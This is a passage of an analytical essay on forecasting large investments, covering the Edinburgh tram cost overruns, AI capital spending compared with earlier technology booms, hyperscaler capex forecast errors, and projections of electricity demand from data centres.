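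### Which projects count as similar

By 2007 the promoter was not using an uplift at all. It had started by choosing a convenient class. In 2005 the available funding was 54 percent above the base cost, so the choice of class determined whether the tram looked affordable:

| Class | Completed projects | Uplift | Within the funding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard civil engineering | 3 (all roads) | 44% | Yes |
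| Rail, 80% certainty | 46 | 57% | No |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | 66% | No |

The promoter treated the tram as standard civil engineering. Its risk manager told the inquiry that the higher allowance "would just compromise the deliverability of the system", according to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*. The company then cut the 44 percent uplift to 24 percent because it believed it was managing the risks well, and later cut it to zero. Flyvbjerg told the inquiry that such cuts need evidence, such as a team's documented record of beating the average. Confidence in the team is not enough, because the uplift is meant to correct overconfidence.

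Instead of applying the uplift, the promoter analyzed risk item by item. Its staff listed everything that might go wrong, estimated the probability and cost of each event, and ran a simulation to combine them. The simulation gave a 90 percent chance that an allowance of 15 percent would be enough, but judging by the record for rail projects, the chance was 68 percent. The promoter defended its allowance as more cautious than the official method, but Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculated that the official method required £72.6 million, while the promoter had allowed £51.6 million.

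The promoter also compared the tram with seven recent light-rail schemes in Britain and Ireland, none of which had overrun by more than 25 percent. Seven cases provide little evidence about rare disasters, although these schemes seemed a reasonable class and were closer to Edinburgh's than a list of railways around the world. In a larger set of 63 light-rail projects, 6 percent overran by at least 143 percent. Flyvbjerg and Budzier also found that light rail was statistically similar to other rail, so a narrower class would have excluded useful data.

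### AI investment as a share of the economy

Forecasters of AI investment have no equivalent of the 46 railways. They usually compare AI spending with spending in earlier periods when a new technology needed a lot of construction, measuring both as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts AI investment in the United States at 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026, 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. It puts the peaks of earlier build-outs of general-purpose technologies, which are used by many industries, at 2 to 5 percent.

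The 2026 figure is $581 billion, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. At that GDP, the historical range is $0.65 trillion to $1.6 trillion a year, and the forecast for 2028 is $0.9 trillion. If AI follows the record, its peak could be anywhere from 11 percent above this year's spending to nearly three times this year's spending. That range is too wide for deciding how many power stations to build, and it doesn't show when the peak would come.

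Goldman Sachs' range looks less solid beside other estimates of the same booms. For telecommunications, the most recent case, *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) puts the peak at 1.2 percent of GDP in 2000, and the analyst Paul Kedrosky puts it at 1 percent (reported in Advisor Perspectives, 2025). Both are well below Goldman Sachs' minimum of 2 percent. Electrification may be below it too. The economics newsletter Apricitas finds that the AI boom is already a far larger share of the economy than the electricity, broadband and interstate highway build-outs were at their peaks.

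Estimates for American railways vary even more. Kedrosky puts railway investment at 6 percent of GDP. A College of William & Mary working paper, which tripletao quotes in a forum comment, gives an average of 2.9 percent for the 1850s and 4.3 percent for 1848 to 1854, though its wording is not entirely clear about which years' investment the higher figure includes. A chart from the investment company Vanguard shows railway investment peaking at about 1.3 percent, but it seems to measure the rise in investment since each boom began, because its line for AI starts at zero and briefly goes negative, which a share of GDP could not do.

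Britain's railway boom of the 1840s was probably larger than any of these except Kedrosky's. The mathematician Odlyzko, who has studied the railway manias, estimates that it lasted about five years and cost the equivalent of $4 to $5 trillion, scaled to the American economy when he was writing. That is 2.5 to 3 percent of today's American GDP a year, and a larger share of GDP at the time he wrote, when the economy was smaller.

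### What counts as AI investment

The figures for AI also depend on definitions. Goldman Sachs counts only investment inside the United States. Slok divides the hyperscalers' capex, including what they spend abroad, by American GDP and gets about 3 percent a year for 2027 to 2029. A Brookings Institution paper also counts power systems. Its central case is $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.63 percent of GDP, as reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026). According to Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, this would exceed the railway boom that ended in the crash of 1873.

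So one forecast puts AI comfortably inside the historical range and another has it breaking the record, partly because they measure different things. Official statistics can also obscure AI spending. Advisor Perspectives attributes much of the gap between companies' reported AI spending and official domestic investment figures to imported equipment, which the official figures leave out. Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (2026) uses government data for computers, but these include ordinary office equipment, so a fall in laptop purchases can mask part of the growth in AI servers.

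A fair comparison would use the same definition of investment for every boom. If the measure for AI includes power stations, the measure for railways should include the coal mines and ironworks that supplied them. Historians can probably reconstruct some of this spending, but modern national accounts did not exist in the 1850s.

### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

Even if past booms were measured perfectly, there would still be few of them to compare. Parekh (2026), in *'Bigger than a Breadbox' in AI*, lists the booms in the Brookings comparison as railways, electrification, canals, highways, and telecoms and the internet. If these five are the whole class, and a new boom is equally likely to rank anywhere among them, the chance that it will be larger than all *n* earlier cases is 1/(*n* + 1), or one in six. The chance that it will be smaller than all of them is the same, so a range from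 the smallest to the largest of the five has only a two-thirds chance of containing the next one. With 46 cases, as for railways, the chance that the next one will be the largest is about 2 percent.

These booms are also famous because they were large, so they are a poor sample of new technologies in general. This matters less for AI than it would have in 2022, because AI spending is already larger than spending on most technologies ever gets. On Slok's figures, it passed the telecoms peak in 2025, when hyperscaler capex reached 1.4 percent of GDP. A forecaster estimating how high AI spending might go should therefore now leave telecoms out, which leaves even fewer cases.

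Choosing other booms for comparison would raise the ceiling. American housing investment peaked at 6.6 percent of GDP in 2005, by Slok's count. Franz (2026), in *Is AI the new China Shock?*, compares AI with China's capital spending after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, which he considers the largest such boom the world had seen up to then. Both show that an economy can put more than 5 percent of its output into a boom if it has a reason to, though neither was a build-out of a new technology. An investor with a position in AI shares can choose past booms that support that position, much as Edinburgh's promoter chose the class that made its project affordable.

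A much wider reference class covers how investment booms end, though it doesn't help estimate how much companies will spend in 2028. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) describes about 200 booms that required physical construction, drawn from nearly 800 technologies. Three-quarters ended in a bust, and in those, share prices fell by a median of 58 percent within three years of their peak. With 200 cases, including British bicycles and American nuclear power, there is less risk of having picked only the famous ones. Warren and Gildea also point to a difference from past busts, in which companies built ahead of paying customers. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143 percent of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, although it would have to grow 64 percent a year to cover those committed for the next two years.

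### Whether AI could pay for a larger share

AI might also raise economic growth enough to make the old shares irrelevant. Part of the effect is that the same share of a larger economy is worth more. If GDP grows 5 percent a year in dollar terms from 2026, the top of the historical range will be worth about $2 trillion in 2030. At 10 percent a year, it will be worth about $2.4 trillion, a modest difference for a doubling of growth.

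A change in the share of GDP invested could matter much more. An investor who expects AI to do most human work has no reason to stop at the share that railways reached. However, railways and electricity also raised growth, so the historical shares already reflect some of this effect. To justify a larger share, AI would have to raise growth by more than they did, and soon enough to pay for chips that become outdated within years, whereas a railway embankment can last a century.

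Growth may also fail to benefit the investors who paid for it. Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, argues that British railway investors in the 1840s had trustworthy figures showing that demand would fall short, but kept investing for years. The boom was a disaster for them but left the country with a very useful national network. A forecaster who is right about AI's benefits could therefore still overestimate or underestimate how long investors will fund it.

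### Is a wide range better than none?

Flyvbjerg accepts that the method can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. He argues that the alternative is worse, because forecasters who ignore past cases rely on a story about the present one, and people's stories about their own plans are usually too optimistic. He told the Edinburgh inquiry that nobody is clever enough to improve on the historical data by working out what will happen to a particular project.

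That is convincing for railways, where he had dozens of cases and a measured forecast error for each, which can be used to correct a new forecast. It is weaker for AI because the list of past booms shows only how large they became, so nobody can use it to tell whether Goldman Sachs' 2.8 percent for 2028 is too high or too low.

Goldman Sachs' range can still help test a trend. If AI investment in the United States grew from $581 billion at about 70 percent a year, the recent growth rate of hyperscaler capex, and GDP grew 5 percent a year in dollar terms, investment would reach 4.7 percent of GDP in 2028 and 7.6 percent in 2029. Anyone who expects three more years of this growth is therefore forecasting a larger boom than any in the range, and should be able to explain where the money will come from. One more year would bring investment to about 2.9 percent of GDP, which needs no such explanation.

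## Company-by-company forecasts of AI capital spending, 2024 to 2027

Past booms suggest how large AI investment might become, but suppliers and investors also need a figure for next year. They usually use the consensus, which is the average of Wall Street analysts' published forecasts. Analysts forecast each hyperscaler separately, and adding the company averages gives a total. The consensus was far too low for 2024, 2025 and 2026, even though the item-by-item method should suit a short list with no large item missing.

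### How analysts arrive at a number

Analysts rely heavily on guidance, a company's public forecast of its own spending. The large technology companies tend to give their first figure for a year early in that year and update it quarterly. Before then they mostly give hints. In October 2025, Alphabet, Google's parent company, predicted a "significant increase" for 2026. In February 2026, it gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion, more than double its 2025 spending (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

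Once a company has issued spending guidance, analysts' forecasts stay close to it. In July 2026 their average forecast for Alphabet was $187.8 billion, within the company's guidance of $180 billion to $190 billion, according to S&P Global (2026). Alphabet then raised its guidance to between $195 billion and $205 billion, entirely above that average forecast.

Analysts' forecasts are less accurate before a company issues guidance. KPRC's *Meta shares slide after company projects higher expenses for 2026* (2025) puts analysts' October 2025 forecast for Meta at $97 billion. (The article calls this "expenses", but the amount only makes sense as capex.) A year later Meta expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion, so the analysts' forecast had been about 30 percent too low.

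Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the guidance for the four largest spenders, in billions of dollars for 2026:

| Company | Early 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

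### Three years of low forecasts

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, consensus estimates implied that the hyperscalers' capital spending would grow about 20 percent that year. Actual growth exceeded 50 percent in both years, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025).

The forecasts for 2026 were worse. Nguyen and Bary, in *A $400 billion bonanza*, reported in August 2025 that Wall Street expected Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to spend $350 billion in 2025 and $402 billion in 2026. Meta accounted for $25 billion of the roughly $50 billion increase, Google and Amazon for $9 billion each, and Microsoft for $7 billion. The four companies had added $81 billion in 2024 and were on course to add $115 billion in 2025, so under the forecast, the yearly increase would shrink by more than half. Analysts at the investment bank Roth Capital Partners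 called the forecast conservative. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies spent more than $515 billion.

The size of the forecast error depends slightly on Microsoft's accounting. In April 2026 Microsoft said it would spend $190 billion in the calendar year. In July it lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25, so more of its future leases will be operating leases, which do not count as capex, instead of finance leases, which do. Microsoft (2026) lowered its guidance to about $175 billion and said that its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. The four companies' combined guidance in August was therefore between $720 billion and $745 billion, when it would have been between $735 billion and $760 billion without the change. The forecasts from August 2025 predate the change, so the higher range is the fairer comparison, and they were 46 percent below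 its midpoint.

The companies also define capex differently. Amazon's guidance covers cash spending. Meta includes the principal it pays on finance leases each year, while Microsoft counts the full value of a finance lease when the lease begins. A ten-year finance lease on a $10 billion building would add $10 billion to Microsoft's capex in the first year, but an average of $1 billion a year to Meta's.

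Microsoft's financial year ends in June, which can also distort totals across companies. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* puts Microsoft's capex for the 2026 financial year at just over $145 billion. Microsoft expects about $170 billion for calendar 2026, so adding the financial-year figure to other companies' calendar-year figures would understate the total by about $25 billion.

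### Why the errors did not cancel

Nearly all the errors were in the same direction. Between early 2026 and October, the midpoint of capital spending guidance rose 10 percent at Amazon, 11 percent at Google and 12 percent at Meta. The sum of the three rose 11 percent, so adding them up canceled none of the error. The formula for adding errors gives this result when the correlation between them is close to 1.

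Part of the cause is that analysts rely on the same company guidance. Averaging thirty forecasts does little good if all thirty started from the same company figure and that figure was too low. Some guidance has been too low even a few months ahead. Microsoft expected to spend $30 billion in the quarter to September 2025 and spent $34.9 billion, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

Analysts also kept expecting the boom to slow, which made their forecasts more cautious. The hyperscalers' capex was growing 75 percent a year in the third quarter of 2025. According to Goldman Sachs, analysts expected growth to fall to 49 percent in the next quarter and to 25 percent by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, capex at Fitzgerald's four companies was 84 percent higher than a year before.

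The companies also all sell computing power to AI developers and users, so if demand is stronger than expected, several will probably raise their budgets at once. They buy from the same suppliers too. About $25 billion of the $190 billion that Microsoft announced in April was due to higher component prices, according to TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026).

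Memory chips are scarce, so a company that buys more than forecast leaves fewer for the others, and errors in the companies' forecast quantities should partly cancel. This could make a forecast of the total number of chips more accurate. But the shortage also raises the price for every company, which makes the forecasts of their spending in dollars wrong all at once.

Some errors in company forecasts cancel out in the total. In October 2026 Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, while Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity it was renting, so the bottom of the combined range stayed at $720 billion. Adding up companies helps smooth out problems like late deliveries, but these have been small compared with the growth all the companies share.

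TrendForce, a market research firm, forecasts a wider group that includes Oracle and the large Chinese cloud companies. Its forecast for 2026 nearly doubled in a year:

| Date of forecast | Companies | Capex in 2026 | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 8 | $520 billion | 24% |
| November 2025 | 8 | $600 billion | 40% |
| February 2026 | 8 | $710 billion | 61% |
| May 2026 | 9 | $830 billion | 79% |
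| August 2026 | 9 | $887 billion | 91% |
| October 2026 | 9 | $957 billion | 106% |

Adding ByteDance as the ninth company accounts for some of the increase in dollars but hardly affects the growth rates. The timing of the revisions suggests that TrendForce also depends on company guidance. Its *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) came out shortly before the autumn earnings reports, and *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) followed three and a half weeks later, just after them. The May forecast also came out after companies had raised their guidance.

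### Would extending the trend have worked better?

A forecaster could have ignored the companies and extended the growth of the total. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* has yearly figures from 2020, when the hyperscalers spent $97 billion, which allow a rough test of two simple rules. One assumes that spending will grow as fast as it did the year before, and the other that it will grow at its average rate since 2020. In billions of dollars, they would have given:

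| Year | Spending | Last year's growth | Average growth since 2020 | Consensus near the start of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 154 | 193 (25% too high) | 204 (32% too high) | – |
| 2024 | 241 | 149 (38% too low) | 180 (25% too low) | 185 (23% too low) |
| 2025 | 416 | 377 (9% too low) | 303 (27% too low) | 289 (30% too low) |
| 2026 | 777 (expected) | 718 (8% too low) | 557 (28% too low) | 527 (32% too low) |

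The consensus figures for 2024 and 2025 come from applying Goldman Sachs' 20 percent to Vanguard's totals. The 2026 figure is the consensus Goldman Sachs reported in December 2025, which may cover a slightly different group of companies.

Assuming that spending would grow at the previous year's rate would have been much more accurate than the consensus in 2025 and 2026. But the same rule would have missed the fall in 2023, from $159 billion to $154 billion, and then projected another fall for 2024, when spending rose by more than half. Using average growth since 2020 gives steadier forecasts, but since 2024 they have been about as inaccurate as the consensus. So a top-down forecast would have been more accurate than the consensus only if the forecaster had trusted the most recent growth rate, and in early 2024 there was no good reason to do that.

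The dip also shows a weakness in using total capex to measure AI investment, because the total includes other spending. Amazon's capex was $78.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, of which $51.1 billion was for its cloud division. A cut in warehouse building could therefore hide an increase in AI spending.

### Starting from Nvidia's sales

Forecasters can also start from the companies that sell the equipment. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, a Goldman Sachs study from May, begin with Wall Street's estimates of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and work out what else the chips will require. Their assumptions for 2026 lead to the following calculation:

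1. Nvidia receives 75 percent of all spending on AI computing hardware, so dividing its revenue by 0.75 gives the total.
2. Each processor costs $80,500, including its share of the server, so dividing the total by that price gives the number of processors.
3. A processor draws 3 kilowatts, or 3.6 with cooling and other overheads.
4. A data centre costs $15 million per megawatt, or $54,000 per processor. Existing buildings provide 15 percent of the space, which lowers the average to about $46,000.
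5. New power supply costs $2,500 per kilowatt, or $9,000 per processor.

Every $80,500 of computing hardware comes with about $55,000 of buildings and power equipment. The model puts worldwide AI capital spending at $765 billion in 2026, which implies about 5.6 million processors and $340 billion of revenue for Nvidia.

The model doesn't use a list of buyers, so it can't leave one out, but it relies on an assumption about Nvidia's market share. Small changes in its assumptions change the total a lot. If Nvidia's share were 65 percent instead of 75, the total would be $883 billion. If data centres cost $20 million per megawatt, which is within the range Lee and Greenbaum report for new ones, the total would be about $850 billion. They describe the model as a way to explore scenarios, not a forecast. They find that the useful life of a chip matters most over several years, because a shorter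 life means buying replacements sooner.

It is also less independent of the company-by-company forecasts than it looks, because analysts who estimate Nvidia's revenue presumably pay close attention to what its largest customers say they will spend. The model's estimates date from 3 March 2026, before the hyperscalers raised their guidance in the spring and summer. By August, Goldman Sachs had a different estimate for the same year, about $1 trillion.

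### Goldman Sachs' sum and its two checks

For the August estimate, Goldman Sachs went back to adding up spending company by company. It started with the consensus estimate of $794 billion for the American hyperscalers and subtracted what they had spent in 2022, because its analysts believe nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. It then added spending by other public companies involved in AI, private companies whose spending the press had reported, and companies outside the United States.

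If the hyperscalers spent $159 billion in 2022, as in Vanguard's figures, then about $635 billion of their 2026 capex counts as AI. Other companies must account for roughly $365 billion, more than a third of the total. Using hyperscaler capex to measure AI spending would miss that $365 billion, though counting the hyperscalers' ordinary spending as AI would offset part of the gap. The 2022 baseline is also debatable. If ordinary capex had grown 10 percent a year since then, for example, the AI estimate would be about $74 billion too high.

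Goldman Sachs compared the result with two other estimates. Its economists based the first on the gross profits of public companies that benefit from the build-out and on how far forecasts of those profits have risen since 2022. For the second, they took the increase in US AI investment from official US data and estimated the rest of the world from trade data. Both estimates came to around $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States.

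Profits that suppliers have already reported are a good check on the buyers' figures, because the same money appears in two sets of accounts prepared by different people. They should also reveal any large buyer missing from the list. The official data come from a third source, but the estimate for other countries assumes that imports and AI investment are linked there as they are in America. The methods diverge somewhat for earlier years, so their agreement is not automatic.

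The checks are much less independent for the part of 2026 that had not happened yet, because forecasts of suppliers' profits depend on the same expected demand as forecasts of hyperscalers' spending. Both have been too low. In April Gartner (2026) forecast semiconductor revenue of $1.3 trillion for the year, and in August it raised the forecast to $1.6 trillion. TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised its forecast for the 2026 memory market from $552 billion to $889 billion in a single revision. The three estimates are therefore good evidence of how much companies are spending now, but their agreement is weak evidence about 2027.

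### Counting a data centre twice, or not at all

Leases can make a sum of companies too high or too low. Suppose a specialist company spends $10 billion on a data centre full of servers and leases it to a hyperscaler. The total depends on the type of lease and on whose spending the forecaster adds up:

| Type of lease | Hyperscaler's capex only | Hyperscaler's and owner's capex |
|---|---|---|
| Finance lease | $10 billion | $20 billion |
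| Operating lease | $0 | $10 billion |

A forecast that counts only hyperscalers' spending will miss a leased data centre if it is on an operating lease. Adding the owner's spending fills that gap, but counts the data centre twice if it is on a finance lease. Goldman Sachs leaves out finance leases where it can, but some companies do not report them separately, so a risk of double counting remains. Microsoft's accounting change moves leases from the first row of the table to the second, so a count of hyperscalers alone will show less spending even though Microsoft is using just as many buildings.

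Some of Meta's arrangements are even harder to classify. It owns 20 percent of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and it will lease the buildings, starting in 2028 and 2029. Fitzgerald, who follows these accounts closely, does not know whether Meta's share, about $8 billion, will appear in its reported capex. For now, the other $33 billion is other investors' spending.

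### Higher prices or more servers

Goldman Sachs' sum and both of its checks are in dollars, so they don't show whether companies are buying more equipment or paying more for it. In 2026 companies have been doing both. TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) forecast that AI server shipments would rise by more than 20 percent in 2026. A year later, TrendForce raised that forecast to 32 percent. Over the same period, its forecast for growth in capital spending rose from 24 percent to 106 percent, so the error in the number of servers was far smaller than the error in dollars.

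IDC's *Servers Market Insights* (2026) shows a similar gap across all servers, including ordinary ones. Spending in the second quarter of 2026 rose 52 percent from a year earlier, but the number of servers rose only 15 percent. Inflation doesn't explain all of the difference, because new AI servers contain more and faster processors. A count of machines therefore understates the growth in computing power.

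Memory is the clearest case of a pure price increase. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) puts the rise in contract prices for servers' main memory at 64 percent in the second half of 2025 and about 270 percent in 2026, which is about a sixfold increase in eighteen months. TrendForce estimates that memory and storage chips will account for 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027.

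TrendForce's estimate that memory will take 68 percent of capex in 2027 looks too high. At the time, TrendForce expected total capex to grow 50 percent that year, so spending on everything except memory would have to fall by about 9 percent during a building boom. Google put about 35 percent of its infrastructure investment into data centres in the third quarter of 2026. If it did the same in 2027 and spent 68 percent on memory, it would have nothing left for processors. Still, the rise in memory prices is large enough to distort any forecast in dollars, even if memory's share turns out much lower.

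In October TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast for cloud providers' capital spending from 50 to 60 percent, which takes the total past $1.5 trillion. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists TrendForce's reasons: higher server prices, higher component prices caused by shortages, and advance payments that some suppliers require to guarantee delivery. The extra ten points add about $96 billion, and none of the three reasons involves buying more equipment. The advance payments may also only move spending from 2028 into 2027. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise by more than 90 percent in 2027 and shipments by almost 36 percent, so the average server would cost about 40 percent more.

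Higher memory prices bring real revenue to memory companies, which matters to their investors, but they are also a reason to convert dollars into chips at current prices when forecasting how much compute AI developers will have. Lee and Greenbaum expect memory prices to settle as suppliers add capacity, with little effect on the total cost of the build-out through 2031. That may be right over six years, but it did not help with forecasts for 2026.

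### Forecasts for 2027

Published forecasts for 2027 differ by half a trillion dollars, partly because they cover different companies:

| Forecast | Companies | Capex in 2027 | Growth over 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald, October 2026 | 4 | About $1 trillion | 37% |
| Consensus, from Vanguard | Hyperscalers | $1.1 trillion | 42% |
| TrendForce, October 2026 | 9 | More than $1.5 trillion | 60% |

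In August, Morgan Stanley put the consensus forecast for capital spending by cloud companies worldwide at $1.2 trillion and thought spending might reach $1.4 trillion, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *摩根士丹利发声，超大规模云厂商资本开支未放缓，2027年增幅预计达29%* (2026).

The consensus forecast is again for growth to slow sharply. In Vanguard's figures, spending rises to $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion until 2030. Growth at the average rate since 2020 would also bring spending to $1.1 trillion in 2027, while growth at the 2026 rate would bring it to $1.45 trillion.

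A forecaster could correct the consensus by adding the typical past error, as Flyvbjerg does with railway budgets. Spending exceeded the consensus by 30 percent in 2024 and 44 percent in 2025, and will probably exceed it by about 47 percent in 2026. Adding 30 to 47 percent to the 2027 consensus gives $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion. However, three years from one boom are a very small reference class, and their errors have a common cause. The correction would make the forecast worse in a year like 2023.

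To spot a slowdown early, Goldman Sachs watches indicators such as the rental price of AI chips, purchases of memory, and imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea. In August, all of them were near the top of their range since 2022. These indicators are probably more useful for forecasting the next few months than all of 2027.

### Whether the companies can pay

In December 2025 Goldman Sachs expected shortages or investors' patience to limit capex before cash did. Cash has since become much tighter. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft (the cash left from their operations after capex) fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

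If the four companies raise their capex from about $730 billion to $1 trillion in 2027, they will need another $270 billion, more than four times their free cash flow over the past year. Unless their operations bring in at least $200 billion more, they will have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company could fund its plan. Hood expects Microsoft's free cash flow to stay positive but said the company would also raise outside money when the terms were attractive (*Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

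Investors had already begun to object to the spending. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, reported that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on 29 October 2026, the worst trading day in its history, and that Amazon's fell about 7 percent that evening. Spending was only part of the reason, since both companies had missed forecasts for revenue and earnings, and Google's search business was slowing. Microsoft's shares rose about 4 percent after its results.

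None of the four companies announced a cut in response to the sell-off. Amazon and Google kept their guidance for 2026, and Microsoft's reduction came from late deliveries. Amazon said it would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, Google expected a significant increase, and Microsoft expected its spending to accelerate in the first half of the year. But the companies announced these plans just before the shares fell, so they are not evidence of how the sell-off affected spending. AI shares fell further in November, and Microsoft's next report is not due until late January.

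Existing contracts will slow any cut in spending. At the end of September, Google had commitments to buy $924 billion of equipment, energy and other supplies over several years, plus $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that had not begun. A fall in its share price would not cancel these commitments, though it could stop Google from signing more. The hyperscalers also all depend on lenders and shareholders for financing. If investors became unwilling to fund the build-out, forecasts for all the companies could be too high at once, and the errors would not cancel out in the total, just as they did not when the forecasts were all too low.

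## Electricity for data centres: adding up project requests or counting chips

Electric utilities have to plan years ahead for data centres, because power stations and transmission lines usually take longer to build than data centres do. Utilities forecast much of this demand item by item, from the connections that developers request. Analysts can check the total from the top down, by estimating how many AI chips the world's factories will make and how much power those chips will draw. In July 2025, one such check suggested that American utilities were expecting more data centres than the world could fill with chips. A year later, another suggested that there would be more chips than data centres could hold.

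### Electricity use that did not follow the trend

Forecasters had a similar disagreement before the AI boom. AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* lists four studies that extrapolated data centres' electricity use from fast-growing market indicators. They implied that use had doubled since 2010 and would keep rising quickly. Masanet and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, worked item by item from the equipment installed around the world and found that use had risen only 6 percent between 2010 and 2018, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours (TWh). A terawatt-hour is what a steady load of one gigawatt (GW) uses in about six weeks. Over the same eight years, data centres' internet traffic grew more than tenfold and their storage capacity 25-fold, according to DatacenterDynamics.

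Efficiency explains the difference:

*electricity use = amount of computing × electricity per computation*

Computing grew by 550 percent, or 6.5-fold, so electricity per computation must have fallen by a factor of about six. On a typical server it fell by a factor of four, mostly because processors improved and servers used less power when idle. Companies also ran more work on each server and moved work from their own server rooms to large, efficient cloud facilities.

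Total electricity use stayed flat because computing grew about 26 percent a year while electricity per computation fell about 20 percent a year. If electricity per computation had fallen only 10 percent a year, total use would have grown 2.8-fold over those eight years.

Masanet and colleagues thought that efficiency gains could also offset the next doubling of computing, though they warned against complacency. Extending their flat trend would have badly underestimated electricity use in the United States. Data centres there used roughly 60 to 80 TWh around 2017 and 192 TWh in 2024, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026).

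Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that AI laboratories already use efficient facilities, so they can't repeat the electricity savings that came from moving computing to the cloud. Better cooling would save little more. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate that it averaged 1.145 at American AI facilities in 2024, so eliminating cooling and all other overhead would save only about 13 percent of their electricity. Chips are still becoming more efficient, but demand for computing is growing faster.

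### Why connection requests overstate demand

American utilities and grid operators file forecasts of peak demand with the federal energy regulator. The growth they expected over five years rose from 24 GW in their 2022 forecasts to 166 GW in those from 2025, according to *Power Demand Forecasts Revised Up for Third Year Running*, a report from the consultancy Grid Strategies (Wilson, Meyer and colleagues, 2025). Data centres account for about 90 GW of the 2025 figure.

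Many of those data centres exist only as requests. A developer can ask a utility for a connection at little cost, and usually signs a binding contract only after learning the price and the date. Since the wait for power can be long, developers have reason to ask several utilities and build wherever one offers the best terms. The American Public Power Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, told Utility Dive that developers commonly take the same project to several utilities.

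If a developer plans to build one 500-megawatt project but files requests with three utilities, and each includes it in full, their forecasts add up to 1,500 megawatts. If each gives it a one-in-three chance, the total is correct, but each utility's own forecast is still wrong. The one that gets the project has planned for only about 167 of the 500 megawatts it must supply, while the other two have each planned for 167 megawatts they won't need. A utility also rarely knows how many others have received the same request, and it has little past data for estimating the odds.

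London Economics International's *Uncertainty and upward bias are inherent in data center electricity demand projections* (2025) quotes a former Google engineering director who estimated that there were five to ten times as many requests as data centres being built. It also points to the utilities' incentives. A utility that owns its power stations and wires earns a regulated return on what it builds, and its other customers bear much of the cost if a data centre never arrives.

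Real projects can also be late. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF’s New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) finds that companies that have never built a data centre are developing 52 of the 100 largest American projects, which together would need 87 GW. Development, including the work before construction, takes hyperscalers an average of 5.3 years and other developers 8.4. A project announced in 2025 for 2030 could easily finish after the five-year forecast period, even if no one cancels it.

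### What the lists leave out

Lists of projects can also be too short. PacifiCorp, a utility in the western states, leaves new data centres out of its forecast because it expects them to arrange their own power. A list can't include a project nobody has announced. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the total capacity of the announced American projects that BloombergNEF tracks grew by 101 GW, more than twice the capacity of all the data centres running in the country at the end of 2025.

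Some of the largest forecasting errors so far have been underestimates. American data centres had a capacity of more than 47 GW at the end of 2025, 16 percent above BloombergNEF's forecast, according to Utility Dive's *BNEF chip-based model pegs US data center demand at 207 GW* (2026). Texas had 8.9 GW, compared with a forecast of 7.4 GW. Utilities also underestimated growth in total peak demand from all customers. In 2022 they expected it to grow by 18 GW by 2025, and Wilson and colleagues put the growth at 25 GW, although that figure rests on the utilities' updated forecast for 2025 instead of metered demand.

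These errors don't prove that the forecasts for 2030 are too low. Most of the data centres that will open in the next year or two are already under construction, so a list for that period contains few projects that will never be built, and they do little to offset the ones it misses. A five-year list contains many more projects that will never be built, and also misses many more that nobody has announced.

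### From chips to gigawatts

London Economics International tested the utilities' forecasts against the supply of chips. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group, had commissioned the work. The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the data-centre forecasts of utilities and grid operators that cover 77 percent of the American electricity sector. They imply growth of 57 GW from 2025 to 2030.
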